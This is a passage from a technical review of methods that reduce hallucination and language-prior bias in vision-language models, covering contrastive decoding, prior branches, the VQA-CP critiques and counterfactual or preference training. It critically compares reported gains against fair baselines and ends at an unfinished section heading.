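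Chen and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a masked pass can help steer a model towards real objects when it removes image content selectively inside the model. But choosing among five named objects is much easier to control than writing a caption. In a separate experiment, they gave a model two openings to continue, one plain and one with more descriptive detail but no extra objects. The model invented an object in 20.0% of continuations from the plain opening and 31.7% from the descriptive one. All the methods they checked made sampled captions more descriptive, so a correction might favour the right object at each choice and still produce text that leads the model to invent more objects.

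### Blocking the image partway through the model

SIRA builds its masked pass by blocking attention to the image in the later layers. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?*, designed it this way because a noisy image produces unfamiliar internal states. The steps are:

1. Run the early layers once, with the image and text together.
2. Split the computation into two branches near the middle of the network.
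3. In one branch, let the remaining layers use the image as usual. In the other, prevent them from attending to the image vectors.
4. Subtract the blocked branch with the logarithmic rule at a contrast strength of 0.5, and choose the highest-scoring word.

Because the branches share the early layers, a response takes 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 2.1 times for VCD. SIRA uses no cutoff.

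The blocked branch's predictions stay very close to the full branch's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.012, compared with 0.231 for a blurred image. Qin and colleagues regard this as a sign of a clean comparison. It could equally indicate leakage through the shared early layers, which would make the blocked branch a poor estimate of the prior. Placing the split in the middle is a compromise, and accuracy fell when they moved it either way.

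On POPE, SIRA raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 5.4 on Qwen2.5-VL. However, all nine baseline accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 are identical to the ones that Leng and colleagues published for plain sampling, while SIRA always takes the highest-scoring word. Yin and colleagues published likeliest-word results for the same model and question sets, which allow a fairer comparison. Each figure below is an average over the random, popular and adversarial versions:

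| Images | Accuracy, plain sampling | Accuracy, SIRA | Accuracy, likeliest word | "Yes" answers, SIRA | "Yes" answers, likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 81.4% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 47.6% | 40.7% |
| A-OKVQA | 79.1% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 56.8% | 49.5% |
| GQA | 79.0% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 54.6% | 50.1% |

SIRA averages 84.7% over all nine sets, while always choosing the most likely next word averages 84.8%. SIRA is ahead only on COCO, where the plain model outputs "yes" too rarely. The two teams may have used different prompts, so a one-point gap means little, but the five-point gain disappears in this comparison.

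Qin and colleagues argue that a shift towards "yes" doesn't by itself explain SIRA's gains, because accuracy improved even on sets where the baseline already said "yes" more than half the time, and a mere shift should have lowered it there. That argument depends on using the sampled baseline. On the adversarial A-OKVQA questions, SIRA's accuracy of 77.3% is higher than the baseline's 74.0% with sampling, but lower than its 78.8% when the likeliest word is always chosen. The comparison on Qwen2.5-VL also has a problem, because the nine accuracies given for VCD match those that Leng and colleagues reported in 2023 for the older Qwen-VL.

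The caption results are more promising. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, SIRA reduced LLaVA-1.5's score for invented content from 33.7 to 21.6 and raised its coverage of what the image shows from 50.7 to 53.7, so the model did not improve by saying less. On captions of up to 64 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 31.5 to 23.1. These gains still need to be compared with an explicit likeliest-word baseline and a random correction of the same size, neither of which Qin and colleagues report. They check the share of "yes" answers but do not test a constant shift. SIRA has no cutoff, so a cutoff cannot explain its results.

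### Removing a direction learned from edited images

In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026) use edited images before generation to look for a pattern in the model's internal states that accompanies hallucination. Their method, CIPHER, then removes that pattern during generation rather than subtracting a masked pass.

They started with 5,000 COCO images and their captions. GPT-3.5 added plausible but absent objects to each caption, and an image generator partly redrew the picture to match, for example by adding a bunch of grapes. Five versions of each picture gave 25,000 edited images. Dastmalchi and colleagues then ran the model on the original caption twice, once with the real image and once with the edited ones, and subtracted the internal states:

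difference = average state with edited images − state with the real image

Each state is a long list of numbers, so each difference is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, picks out the ones that recur most strongly across the 5,000 examples. CIPHER keeps 8 directions for LLaVA-1.5 and up to 64 for other models. As the model writes, CIPHER removes whatever part of its state lies along them:

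corrected state = state − Σ (state · direction) × direction

The dot product gives the component of the state along a direction, and the sum Σ runs over the directions CIPHER kept. The method needs no second pass, and captioning ran as fast as with greedy decoding.

CIPHER has a better baseline than the early contrastive methods. It uses beam search, and Dastmalchi and colleagues compare it with both beam search and likeliest-word decoding. CHAIR-S fell on all three models:

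| Model | Likeliest word | Beam search | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 18.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 13.6 |

The improvement doesn't seem to come from shorter or vaguer captions. In a related test based on a list of objects, LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned 64.6% of the objects present with CIPHER and 64.1% without it. But the baseline scores come from an earlier paper, and Dastmalchi and colleagues chose the number of directions by trying several values on CHAIR itself, so the reported gains may be somewhat too large.

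Directions from edited images worked better than directions from edited captions, which gave LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR-S of 15.2. Dastmalchi and colleagues take this as evidence that CIPHER removes hallucinations caused by the image side of the model. If so, CIPHER corrects something other than the language prior. The edited images also carry traces of the image generator, which the directions may partly encode. Testing with images that the generator had redrawn from their true captions would help separate the effect of these traces from the effect of the edits.

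The paper doesn't include a control of that kind. It also doesn't include the equivalent of a random correction, which would remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. The cutoff-alone and constant-shift controls matter less here because CIPHER has no plausibility cutoff and its main results come from captions. CIPHER has passed the likeliest-word test, which SIRA has not.

### Four controls for a new method

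1. **Likeliest-word decoding.** Run the unmodified model on the same images and prompts, with the same length limit, and always choose the most likely word. Compare this with the new method making its choices the same way. If the method uses beam search, give the unmodified model beam search too.
2. **Cutoff alone.** If the method uses a plausibility cutoff, keep it at the same value and set the contrast strength to zero. Only the improvement beyond this run can come from the subtraction.
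3. **Constant shift.** On yes-or-no questions, record how much the method changes the log-odds of "yes", average the changes, and add the average to every question. Also tune a constant on separate questions. If either constant does as well as the method, the method has only moved the threshold for answering "yes". In captions, a constant added to every word has no effect, so compare the corrections for real and invented objects at the same position instead.
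4. **Random correction.** Replace the corrections with random numbers of the same mean and spread, drawn separately for each candidate word, and leave the cutoff in place. Repeat with several random seeds. For a method that edits internal states, remove the same number of random directions from the same layers.

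## Learning the prior in a separate branch

Visual contrastive decoding and SIRA estimate the prior by running the model with a noisy or blocked image. An older approach trains part of the model, called a prior branch, to answer without the image and uses its output to represent the prior. This approach comes from visual question answering, but CoFactSum's counterfactual decoder is a prior branch for summaries.

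Visual question answering suited the method because most programs chose from a fixed list of a thousand or more answers, so each question produced a single set of scores to correct. A question is also a normal sentence without its picture, and a small network can learn to guess the answer from the question alone. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that such a network is right about 44% of the time on VQA v2, the second version of the standard dataset.

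A text generator makes the same kind of choice at every word, with its vocabulary as the list, so the subtraction applies directly. The branch is harder to build for text because it has to read the preceding words, which may already contain information from the source.

### A test set with different answers

VQA-CP ("changing priors") rearranges the VQA data to penalise guessing from the question. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) grouped questions by type (their first few words) and correct answer. For example, all the questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" form one group. They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, which received about a third of the data. In the first version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the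 test set.

A program that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.06% on VQA v2 but only 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. It would score zero on VQA-CP v2 if annotators always agreed on the answer. MCB, which won the 2016 competition on the original dataset, fell from 59.71% to 36.33%.

This design lets a program answer some yes-or-no questions without using the picture. If all the questions of one type with the answer "yes" are in the training set, nearly all the test questions of that type have the answer "no", so a program can do very well by giving the opposite of the usual training answer.

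### Branches that disappear after training

RUBi adds a question-only branch during training and removes it afterwards. While the branch is in place, it rescales the main model's score for each answer:

training score = main model's score × σ(branch's score)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In Cadene and colleagues' example, the question is what colour a banana is, and the picture shows a yellow one. The main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.80, and the branch raises this to 0.94. The loss, which determines how much the model changes in response to an example, falls from 0.22 to 0.06. When the picture shows a green banana, the branch's bias towards "yellow" raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns less from examples that match the prior and more from those that contradict it.

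Learned-Mixin, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trains the branch first, on the question type alone. It then trains the main model with the two combined:

combined score = log P(main model) + g × log P(branch)

Here g is a positive number that the model computes for each question, and it tends to be high when the usual answer is likely to be right. For example, g was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer was 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17.

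With g fixed at 1, training pushes the product of the two probabilities towards the right answers, so the main model alone approximates the full probability divided by the prior, the ratio that context-aware decoding uses. This fixed version raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.18% to 39.93%, while learning g raised it to 48.69%. The model can still avoid the correction by setting g near zero and learning the prior itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty that forces the branch to contribute. This raised accuracy to 52.05%, although they acknowledge that they chose the penalty's strength using the test set.

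They also found that a main model can overcorrect. In an artificial three-way classification task, they added a word that usually indicated the correct class in training but was random in the test. In one condition, the model trained with g fixed at 1 assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class this word suggested, when an unbiased model would have assigned 33%. It had learned to cancel out the branch when the branch was unreliable, and it kept doing so after the branch was removed.

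The method also works on text. Learned-Mixin with the penalty raised F1 from 42.54 to 51.84 on a reading test with misleading sentences added to the passages, but lowered it from 80.61 to 75.94 on ordinary passages.

### Subtracting the branch at test time

Counterfactual VQA keeps the branch after training and subtracts its effect. Niu and colleagues argue that discarding the branch also discards the useful part of the prior. In causal terms, RUBi and Learned-Mixin use the natural indirect effect, and Counterfactual VQA uses the total indirect effect.

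The system has three branches. One sees only the question, one sees only the image, and the joint branch sees both. Each gives every answer a score, and the more successful of two ways to combine them adds the scores:

full score = log σ(question + image + joint)

During training, the combined score, the question branch and the image branch each have to predict the right answer. At test time, the system also computes a blocked score, in which a constant c replaces the two branches that see the image:

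blocked score = log σ(question + c + c)

final score = full score − blocked score

The constant c, which stands for "no evidence", is a single learned number. It is the same for every answer, so the blocked branches make a uniform guess. Training sets c so that the blocked scores are about as sharply peaked as the full ones. If c is very high, the blocked score is close to zero for every answer and the subtraction changes almost nothing. As c falls, the subtraction removes more of the question branch's score.

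Suppose the picture shows a green banana and c is 0. With invented scores, the system computes:

| Answer | Question | Image | Joint | Full score | Blocked score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| green | −1 | 0 | 2 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 1.00 |

"Yellow" has the higher full score, but "green" wins after the subtraction, as it should.

If the picture is unclear, and the image and joint scores add up to 1 for both colours, the final scores are 0.08 for "yellow" and 0.62 for "green". The rule picks the colour that is less common in training, even though the picture favours neither. This happens whenever the evidence for two answers is equal and above the "no evidence" level of 2c. This tie-break will often be right on VQA-CP, where the most common training answer is usually wrong.

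### Where the gain comes from

The scores below are for VQA-CP v2. All three systems use the same base model, S-MRL.

| Questions | Base model | RUBi | Counterfactual VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.46 | 47.11 | 55.05 |
| Yes or no | 42.85 | 68.65 | 90.61 |
| Number | 12.81 | 20.28 | 21.50 |
| Other | 43.20 | 43.18 | 45.61 |

The base model does worse than chance on yes-or-no questions because the training answers mislead it. These questions make up about 29% of the test (estimated from how the scores combine) but account for about 84% of Counterfactual VQA's gain. On the open questions in the last row, which cover topics such as colours, objects and sports, Counterfactual VQA gains only 2.4 points and RUBi gains nothing.

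The subtraction improves accuracy beyond what the training alone achieves. When Niu and colleagues trained the three branches but answered from the joint branch alone, accuracy was 48.27%, nearly seven points below the full method. Adding a similar subtraction to RUBi raised its accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%.

The result depends heavily on the value that stands for "no evidence". Niu and colleagues tried two alternatives to the uniform guess. One gives each answer a value based on how common it is in the training data, and the other learns a separate, unconstrained value for each answer.

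| "No evidence" value | All | Yes or no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |
| Training prior | 38.06 | 41.43 | 14.90 | 42.64 |
| Unconstrained | 27.52 | 28.00 | 37.88 | 24.42 |

The gain disappeared with the training prior. The other way of combining the branches was less sensitive, scoring 51.27%, 46.29% and 31.27% with the same three values.

Niu and colleagues defend the uniform value by arguing that a person with no information would guess at random, and that this value gives a safe estimate of the prior's effect. But a trained network with no information would more plausibly favour answers that were common in training. If so, the more realistic description of "no evidence" gives the worse result, and the uniform value is better understood as a setting that works well on this test.

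### Guessing against the training answers

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, criticize three common practices in VQA-CP research. Most methods exploit the fact that answers common in training are rare in the test, whether or not their designers intended it. Researchers also choose settings and stopping points on the test set, because VQA-CP has no separate validation set. Finally, they check performance on ordinary questions by retraining the model on VQA v2, which has more balanced answers, so they are checking a different model from the one they tested on VQA-CP.

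To show how much these practices matter, Teney and colleagues built deliberately crude systems. One ignores the picture and everything in the question except its type, then picks an answer at random, giving higher probability to answers that were less common in training. Another uses an ordinary trained model but rules out its top-ranked answer.

The third, which is closer to a real method, trains the model on the usual examples and on copies that pair each question with a random picture. For the copies, it adds a penalty equal to a weight times the probability of the original answer, since the random picture gives no reason to expect that answer.

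They tested everything on VQA-CP v2 and, where training was involved, without retraining on 8,000 questions held out from the training set:

| System | Held-out, all | Test, all | Test, yes or no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Inverted random answers | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Top answer forbidden | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
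| Random-image penalty, weight 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| Random-image penalty, weight 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

The random answers beat RUBi and Learned-Mixin on yes-or-no questions. They score below Counterfactual VQA's 90.61%, but a program that always chose the rarer answer would presumably score higher. On number questions, the random answers score more than twice as high as Counterfactual VQA.

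The random-image penalty with a weight of 12 matches Counterfactual VQA overall but loses more than ten points on the held-out questions. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, shows a loss of only 2.7 points and so misses most of the decline. The lower weight looks more useful. On open questions, it gains two points in the test set and loses 2.3 in the held-out set, which Teney and colleagues take as a sign of some real improvement.

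They recommend testing the same trained model on held-out and shifted questions, and concentrating on open questions, which are much harder to guess correctly. This seems right, because a two-point gain on open questions is better evidence that a model uses the picture than a forty-point gain on yes-or-no questions.

### Random hints work as well as human ones

Another group of methods tries to overcome the prior by showing the model where to look. HINT and SCR use human annotations to identify the relevant parts of a picture, and train the model to make its answer depend more on those parts. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with hints that pointed to irrelevant or random parts. (All three also worked on the critique by Teney and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.)

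| Hints | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant parts | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant parts | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random parts, changed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The right hints did no better than the wrong ones, so better use of the picture can't explain the eight- or nine-point gain. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training makes the model forget some of the prior, and that forgetting helps only because the test contradicts the prior.

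They then tried to get the same effect without hints. On a fixed 1% of the training questions, they added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. This method reached 48.9%.

Correct hints made the model rely on the relevant parts of the picture only slightly more often. Even when the answer was correct, the part that most affected it was outside the three most relevant parts in 70% of cases for HINT and 80% for SCR.

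*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) partly defends these methods. The models receive a list of features that another program has extracted from the picture, and this list often lacks the object that the question is about. A hint cannot help if it points to an object missing from the list. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when training and testing take account of this. Their result suggests that good hints can work, but it doesn't show that good hints caused the original gains, which random hints reproduced.

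### The evidence from held-out questions

Niu and colleagues did test Counterfactual VQA on held-out training questions. The version that scored 55.05% on the test scored 57.86% there, 3.6 points above the random-image penalty with a weight of 12. (Two other rows of their comparison appear to have swapped labels, to judge from the test scores, but this row is unaffected.)

The breakdown by question type is less favourable. This version answered 90.61% of yes-or-no questions correctly on the test set but only 66.24% on the held-out set, where Teney and colleagues' ordinary model scored 79.45%. A system that took its answers from the picture should do about equally well on both sets. The 24-point gap suggests that this version often answers against the prior even when the prior is right.

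A milder version is better evidence for the method. It uses UpDn, the base model in Teney and colleagues' tests, and the other way of combining the branches. It scored 74.81% on yes-or-no questions in the test and 79.09% in the held-out set. A system that only guessed for or against the usual answer could not do well on both, so this one must be using the picture or the rest of the question. Its overall accuracy was 49.74% in the test and 65.47% in the held-out set, compared with 38.82% and 64.73% for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement in the test was again on yes-or-no questions. The two teams trained their models separately, so the small difference in the held-out scores means little, but there is no sign of a large loss of accuracy.

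Niu and Zhang (2021), two of the researchers behind Counterfactual VQA, concede part of the criticism. They write in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering* that methods of this kind lose a lot of accuracy on ordinary questions and therefore suit only cases where the test distribution is known in advance.

Their remedy trains a new model, without a branch, on a mixture of the correct answers and the corrected predictions (those left after removing the prior), in proportions that vary by training question. If the uncorrected predictions are much better than the corrected ones, the original model probably relied mostly on the prior, so the new model learns mainly from the corrected predictions. Otherwise, it gives more weight to the correct answer.

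This raised Counterfactual VQA's held-out accuracy from 57.86% to 59.96% and left its test accuracy almost unchanged at 55.17%. Learned-Mixin's held-out accuracy rose more, from 58.38% to 63.68%, but its test accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The loss of accuracy on ordinary questions therefore seems largely avoidable, although these figures still depend on VQA-CP and its reversed answers.

### Newer tests and newer models

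Two successors, GQA-OOD and VQA-VS, avoid the reversal and test models on questions whose answers are unusual for that kind of question. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced VQA-VS in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*. They chose its training questions at random from VQA v2. For each of its nine test sets, they grouped questions by type, keyword, object in the picture or some combination of these, and kept the questions whose answers were rare within their group. A model that always says "green" when there is grass in the picture should do badly on one of these sets, even if question type does not bias its answers. Si and colleagues also chose their final models using ordinary validation questions, so that the rare answers could not influence the choice.

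| Model | Ordinary questions | Rare answers for the question type | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 62.03 | 27.33 | 42.65 |
| S-MRL with RUBi | 59.09 | 21.79 | 38.73 |
| UpDn | 65.20 | 32.43 | 46.80 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin and penalty | 56.89 | 33.36 | 45.85 |
| LXMERT | 72.21 | 36.46 | 53.70 |

RUBi was designed to improve accuracy on questions whose answers are rare for their type, but it lowered accuracy even on those. Learned-Mixin raised accuracy on those questions by less than a point and lowered it on ordinary ones by more than eight. LXMERT, which does not correct for the prior but was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, did best on every test. Si and colleagues' main comparison leaves out Counterfactual VQA, so the milder version of that method could still do better than these results suggest.

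VQA-CP nevertheless remained in wide use. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), a survey, still describes it and VQA v2 as the most commonly used datasets for testing robustness. *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering* (Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) extended Counterfactual VQA to subtract the effect of the image-only branch as well as the question-only branch. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose to 60.26%. Most of the improvement came from number questions, where accuracy rose from 21.50% to 59.13%, while accuracy on open questions stayed at 45.99%. Inverted random answers also do well on number questions, so the gain needs to be checked on held-out data before it is taken as evidence of better counting.

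Researchers now more often test generative models with pictures that contradict expectations, such as a three-legged peacock, or with questions about absent objects, as in POPE. It is unclear whether anyone still trains prior branches for current generative models. A second run of the same model needs no extra training, and a branch trained on one dataset would mostly learn that dataset's bias.

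## Training the generator on masked or altered sources

CoFactSum trains a separate decoder and leaves its summariser unchanged, but counterfactual training can also change the generator itself. This involves hiding or altering part of the source and training the generator to respond in a way that suits the change. If a fact in a passage is altered, the answer should change to match. If a picture loses some of its content, the model's confidence in its description should fall. If all the evidence for a detail is removed, the model should omit the detail or indicate that the evidence is missing.

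### Masked objects and reassigned answers

An early version of this training comes from visual question answering. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, use the example of a picture of a man in a green tie, with the question of what colour the tie is. For each training example, their method (CSS) makes an altered copy:

1. Shortlist the objects in the picture whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer.
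2. Estimate how much each object contributes to the probability of the correct answer, by measuring how fast that probability changes with the object's internal representation.
3. Remove the highest-ranked objects, stopping when they account for 65% of the total weight.
4. Show the model only the removed objects, and note which correct answers it can give from them. Delete those answers from the label of the altered picture.

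If the model can answer "green" from the tie alone, the label for the picture without the tie is "not green", which doesn't specify a correct answer. About half of the copies keep the picture whole and replace an important word in the question, such as "tie", with a mask symbol.

Like the random-image penalty of Teney and colleagues, CSS lowers the probability of the usual answer when the evidence for it is missing. On VQA-CP v2, where the usual training answer is mostly wrong, this can raise accuracy even if the model uses the picture no better. CSS raised the accuracy of Learned-Mixin with its penalty from 52.45% to 58.95%, with yes-or-no questions accounting for about two-thirds of the gain. The ordinary UpDn model, which has no prior branch, improved only from 39.68% to 41.16%. Accuracy on open questions rose by 2.7 points with Learned-Mixin and 1.6 points with UpDn, so CSS probably has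 a small real benefit.

Chen and colleagues also report that the objects with the most influence on the answers became more relevant to the questions. But they measured relevance with the same name-similarity measure that CSS uses to choose what to mask, so the training partly guaranteed this result. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), replaces the all-or-nothing labels with graded ones.

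### Passages with swapped facts

For text, the swaps that Longpre and colleagues use in conflict tests can also serve as training data. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, train a model on questions with four kinds of passage:

| Passage | Answer the model learns to give | Label it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | The correct answer | From context |
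| Answers it with a swapped fact | The swapped answer | From context |
| Does not answer the question | Its own answer from before this training | Irrelevant context |
| No passage | Its own answer from before this training | Empty context |

In one example, the question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, and the altered passage describes Waters reuniting with his bandmates from the Rolling Stones. The trained model answers "The Rolling Stones (from context)". Without this training, the model answers "Pink Floyd", even after fine-tuning on ordinary data.

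The third row of the table describes a fix for a fault in ordinary training data. Many question sets include retrieved passages that do not contain the answer, yet still require the model to give the correct one. The model can then answer correctly only from memory, so it learns to ignore the passages. Li and colleagues therefore count a passage as relevant only if the answer follows from it logically. For one dataset, they found that checking whether the passage contained the answer let through too many irrelevant passages, so they added filters for word overlap and entailment.

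They also include irrelevant passages on the right topic, which are harder to recognise as irrelevant. One question asks how British art survived in Normandy, with a passage about Norman art in Britain. Models without this training copy "stonework or metalwork" from the passage. The trained model answers "In museums (irrelevant context)". It labels the passage correctly, but "in museums" is a guess from the prior. Such a guess may be acceptable in general question answering, but it would be an unsupported claim in a summary. A summariser would need a different target for the third row, such as a statement that the document does not contain the answer.

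Li and colleagues report that their training made models from the T5 and PaLM families better at using relevant passages and at ignoring irrelevant ones. They judge that training on swapped facts alone improves only the use of relevant passages.

### Preferences that ignore the source

Other researchers show the model two responses to the same prompt and train it to favour one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares how much training has changed the probability of each response:

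gain(response | source) = log [P(response | source) now / P(response | source) before training]

loss = −log σ(b × [gain(preferred | source) − gain(rejected | source)])

As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Both gains start at zero, so the loss starts at 0.69. It falls as the preferred response's gain increases relative to the rejected response's gain.

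*Context-DPO* (2024) applies this loss to text, using preference data that favours responses faithful to the passage. Both responses in a pair are compared given the same passage, so the loss encourages the model to use the passage only if it is needed to tell which response is better. It is needed when facts have been swapped, because "The Rolling Stones" is a better answer than "Pink Floyd" only according to the altered passage.

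Preference data about images often let a model lower its loss without using the images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about pictures, the model trained without images did about as well or slightly better. The preferred responses presumably differ from the rejected ones in ways that show in the text alone, such as more cautious wording, and a model can learn to favour that wording whatever the picture shows.

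Their method, mDPO, keeps the ordinary loss and adds one that fixes the response and varies the image:

image loss = −log σ(b × [gain(preferred | image) − gain(preferred | cropped image)])

The cropped image is a random piece covering less than 20% of the original. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response with both the full image and the crop. The ordinary loss falls if the rejected response's probability grows by a smaller factor, but the image loss stays at 0.69 because the two gains cancel. The image loss falls only if the preferred response becomes more dependent on the full image.

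The model could also lower both losses while making the preferred response less likely, as long as the alternatives lose even more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of decline with ordinary DPO, so they added an anchor that rewards a positive gain:

anchor loss = −log σ(b × gain(preferred | image))

The complete loss is the sum of all three. In the results below, a lower CHAIR-S means fewer descriptions with invented objects, and coverage, an AMBER metric, measures how many of the objects in the image the model mentions.

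| Model | Training | MMHalBench score (0–6) | CHAIR-S | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 2.11 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| Bunny 3B | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| Bunny 3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 2.19 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

Bunny's coverage fell by eight points, so part of its improvement probably came from mentioning less. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is more convincing, because inventions fell by 19 points while coverage rose slightly.

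The image loss accounts for most of the gain. Bunny's CHAIR-S was 40.3 when Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed the image loss, compared with 34.3 when they removed only the anchor. Bunny's score on questions that assume something false about the picture also improved, from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO.

The choice of rejected image also matters. CHAIR-S was 33.7 when the rejected images were crops covering 20–50% of the picture and 40.7 when they were unrelated pictures. Wang, Zhou and colleagues explain that an unrelated picture is too easy to reject. For example, a model can reject a picture of a beach as a match for a description of a kitchen without checking the description's details.

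### Rewarding a difference between two passes

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question and a program checks the final answers. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average. The standard version is GRPO, which also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. DAPO, a variant, removes this penalty and skips questions on which the responses are all correct or all incorrect.

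A correct answer guessed from the question earns the same reward as one read from the picture. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and traced 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for depending on the image:

objective = accuracy term − b × drift + g × KL(full pass ‖ masked pass) − e × [entropy(full pass) + entropy(masked pass)]

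KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and g, usually 0.01 or 0.02, is the weight of the new reward. The masked pass recalculates the probabilities of the response already written, with a random 60% of the image's patches blacked out. The entropy terms, which some versions leave out, discourage the model from spreading its probability over many words.

The divergence measures how much the output changes, not whether it changes for the better. A model that misreads a 4 in a diagram as a 7 and becomes unsure when the mask covers the digit gets the same kind of reward as a model that reads the 4 correctly, and only the accuracy term distinguishes the two.

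Wang, Guo and colleagues report relative improvements of 4.4–17.5%, but some of their own controls come close to PAPO. These are average accuracies over nine sets of questions, most of them about mathematics and diagrams:

| Baseline | Model | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3B | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 3B | 50.18 | 53.15 |
| DAPO | 3B | 52.40 | 55.24 |
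| GRPO | 7B | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 7B | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| DAPO | 7B | 55.01 | 63.16 |
| DAPO with an entropy term | 7B | 62.27 | 63.16 |

The largest gain, from 55.01% to 63.16%, mostly reflects a baseline that broke down late in training. Adding an entropy term to that baseline brings it within 0.9 points of the higher score. Removing the drift penalty from GRPO brings the 7-billion-parameter model within 0.4 points of PAPO's best GRPO result.

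The evidence is better for the 3-billion-parameter model. The version of PAPO that beat GRPO by two points there had no entropy terms, so it added only the perception reward to GRPO.

One counting test also has a large effect on the 7-billion-parameter results. PAPO raised accuracy on that test from 73.9% to 89.8%, but raised the average on the other three sets that depend most on the image only from 47.5% to 49.2%.

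In a separate check of 60 questions that the GRPO model had missed because it misread the picture, PAPO answered 41% correctly. This figure is hard to interpret without a second GRPO model for comparison. The check included only questions the first one got wrong, so another model would probably get some of them right by chance.

### Masking inside the model

PAPO's random mask may cover empty background and leave the relevant detail visible. *CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's attention to choose what to hide. It selects the image parts that receive attention from the question's words more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the masked pass, it replaces the information that attention draws from those parts with the average over the whole image. The rest of the objective is nearly the same as PAPO's.

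On a 3-billion-parameter model and ten test sets, the average accuracies were:

| Added to the baseline | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.88 | 55.60 |
| PAPO | 54.59 | 57.24 |
| CFPO | 55.30 | 58.49 |

CFPO with DAPO also uses an entropy term to stabilise training. Without that term, it still scored 57.38%, 1.8 points above DAPO, so the term does not explain the whole gain.

The methods helped mainly with diagrams and problem-solving, and did little to reduce false reports of objects, which POPE tests for. With DAPO, accuracy on POPE was 88.37% for the baseline, 86.37% with PAPO and 88.46% with CFPO.

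Yu and colleagues also report a much larger gain on Qwen3-VL 2B, from 49.30% with PAPO to 55.92% with CFPO. But they took the baseline scores from the PAPO paper instead of rerunning those models, so differences in testing may explain part of the gain.

Using attention to choose what to mask causes the same difficulty here as in CoFactSum. In one of CFPO's examples, the question asks for the text below an athlete's number, and the baseline models report the number, "HW7", instead. If a model attends to "HW7", the mask hides it, and the divergence term rewards the model for depending on it. Yu and colleagues argue that their method makes the model attend to relevant parts, but that effect has to come from the accuracy reward.

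A model can also give a correct final answer with poor reasoning. The CFPO model correctly answers 2 when asked how many pieces of pizza would remain if half were eaten, but its explanation is that all the slices had been taken out, leaving one from each half.

### Leaving out an object that is missing

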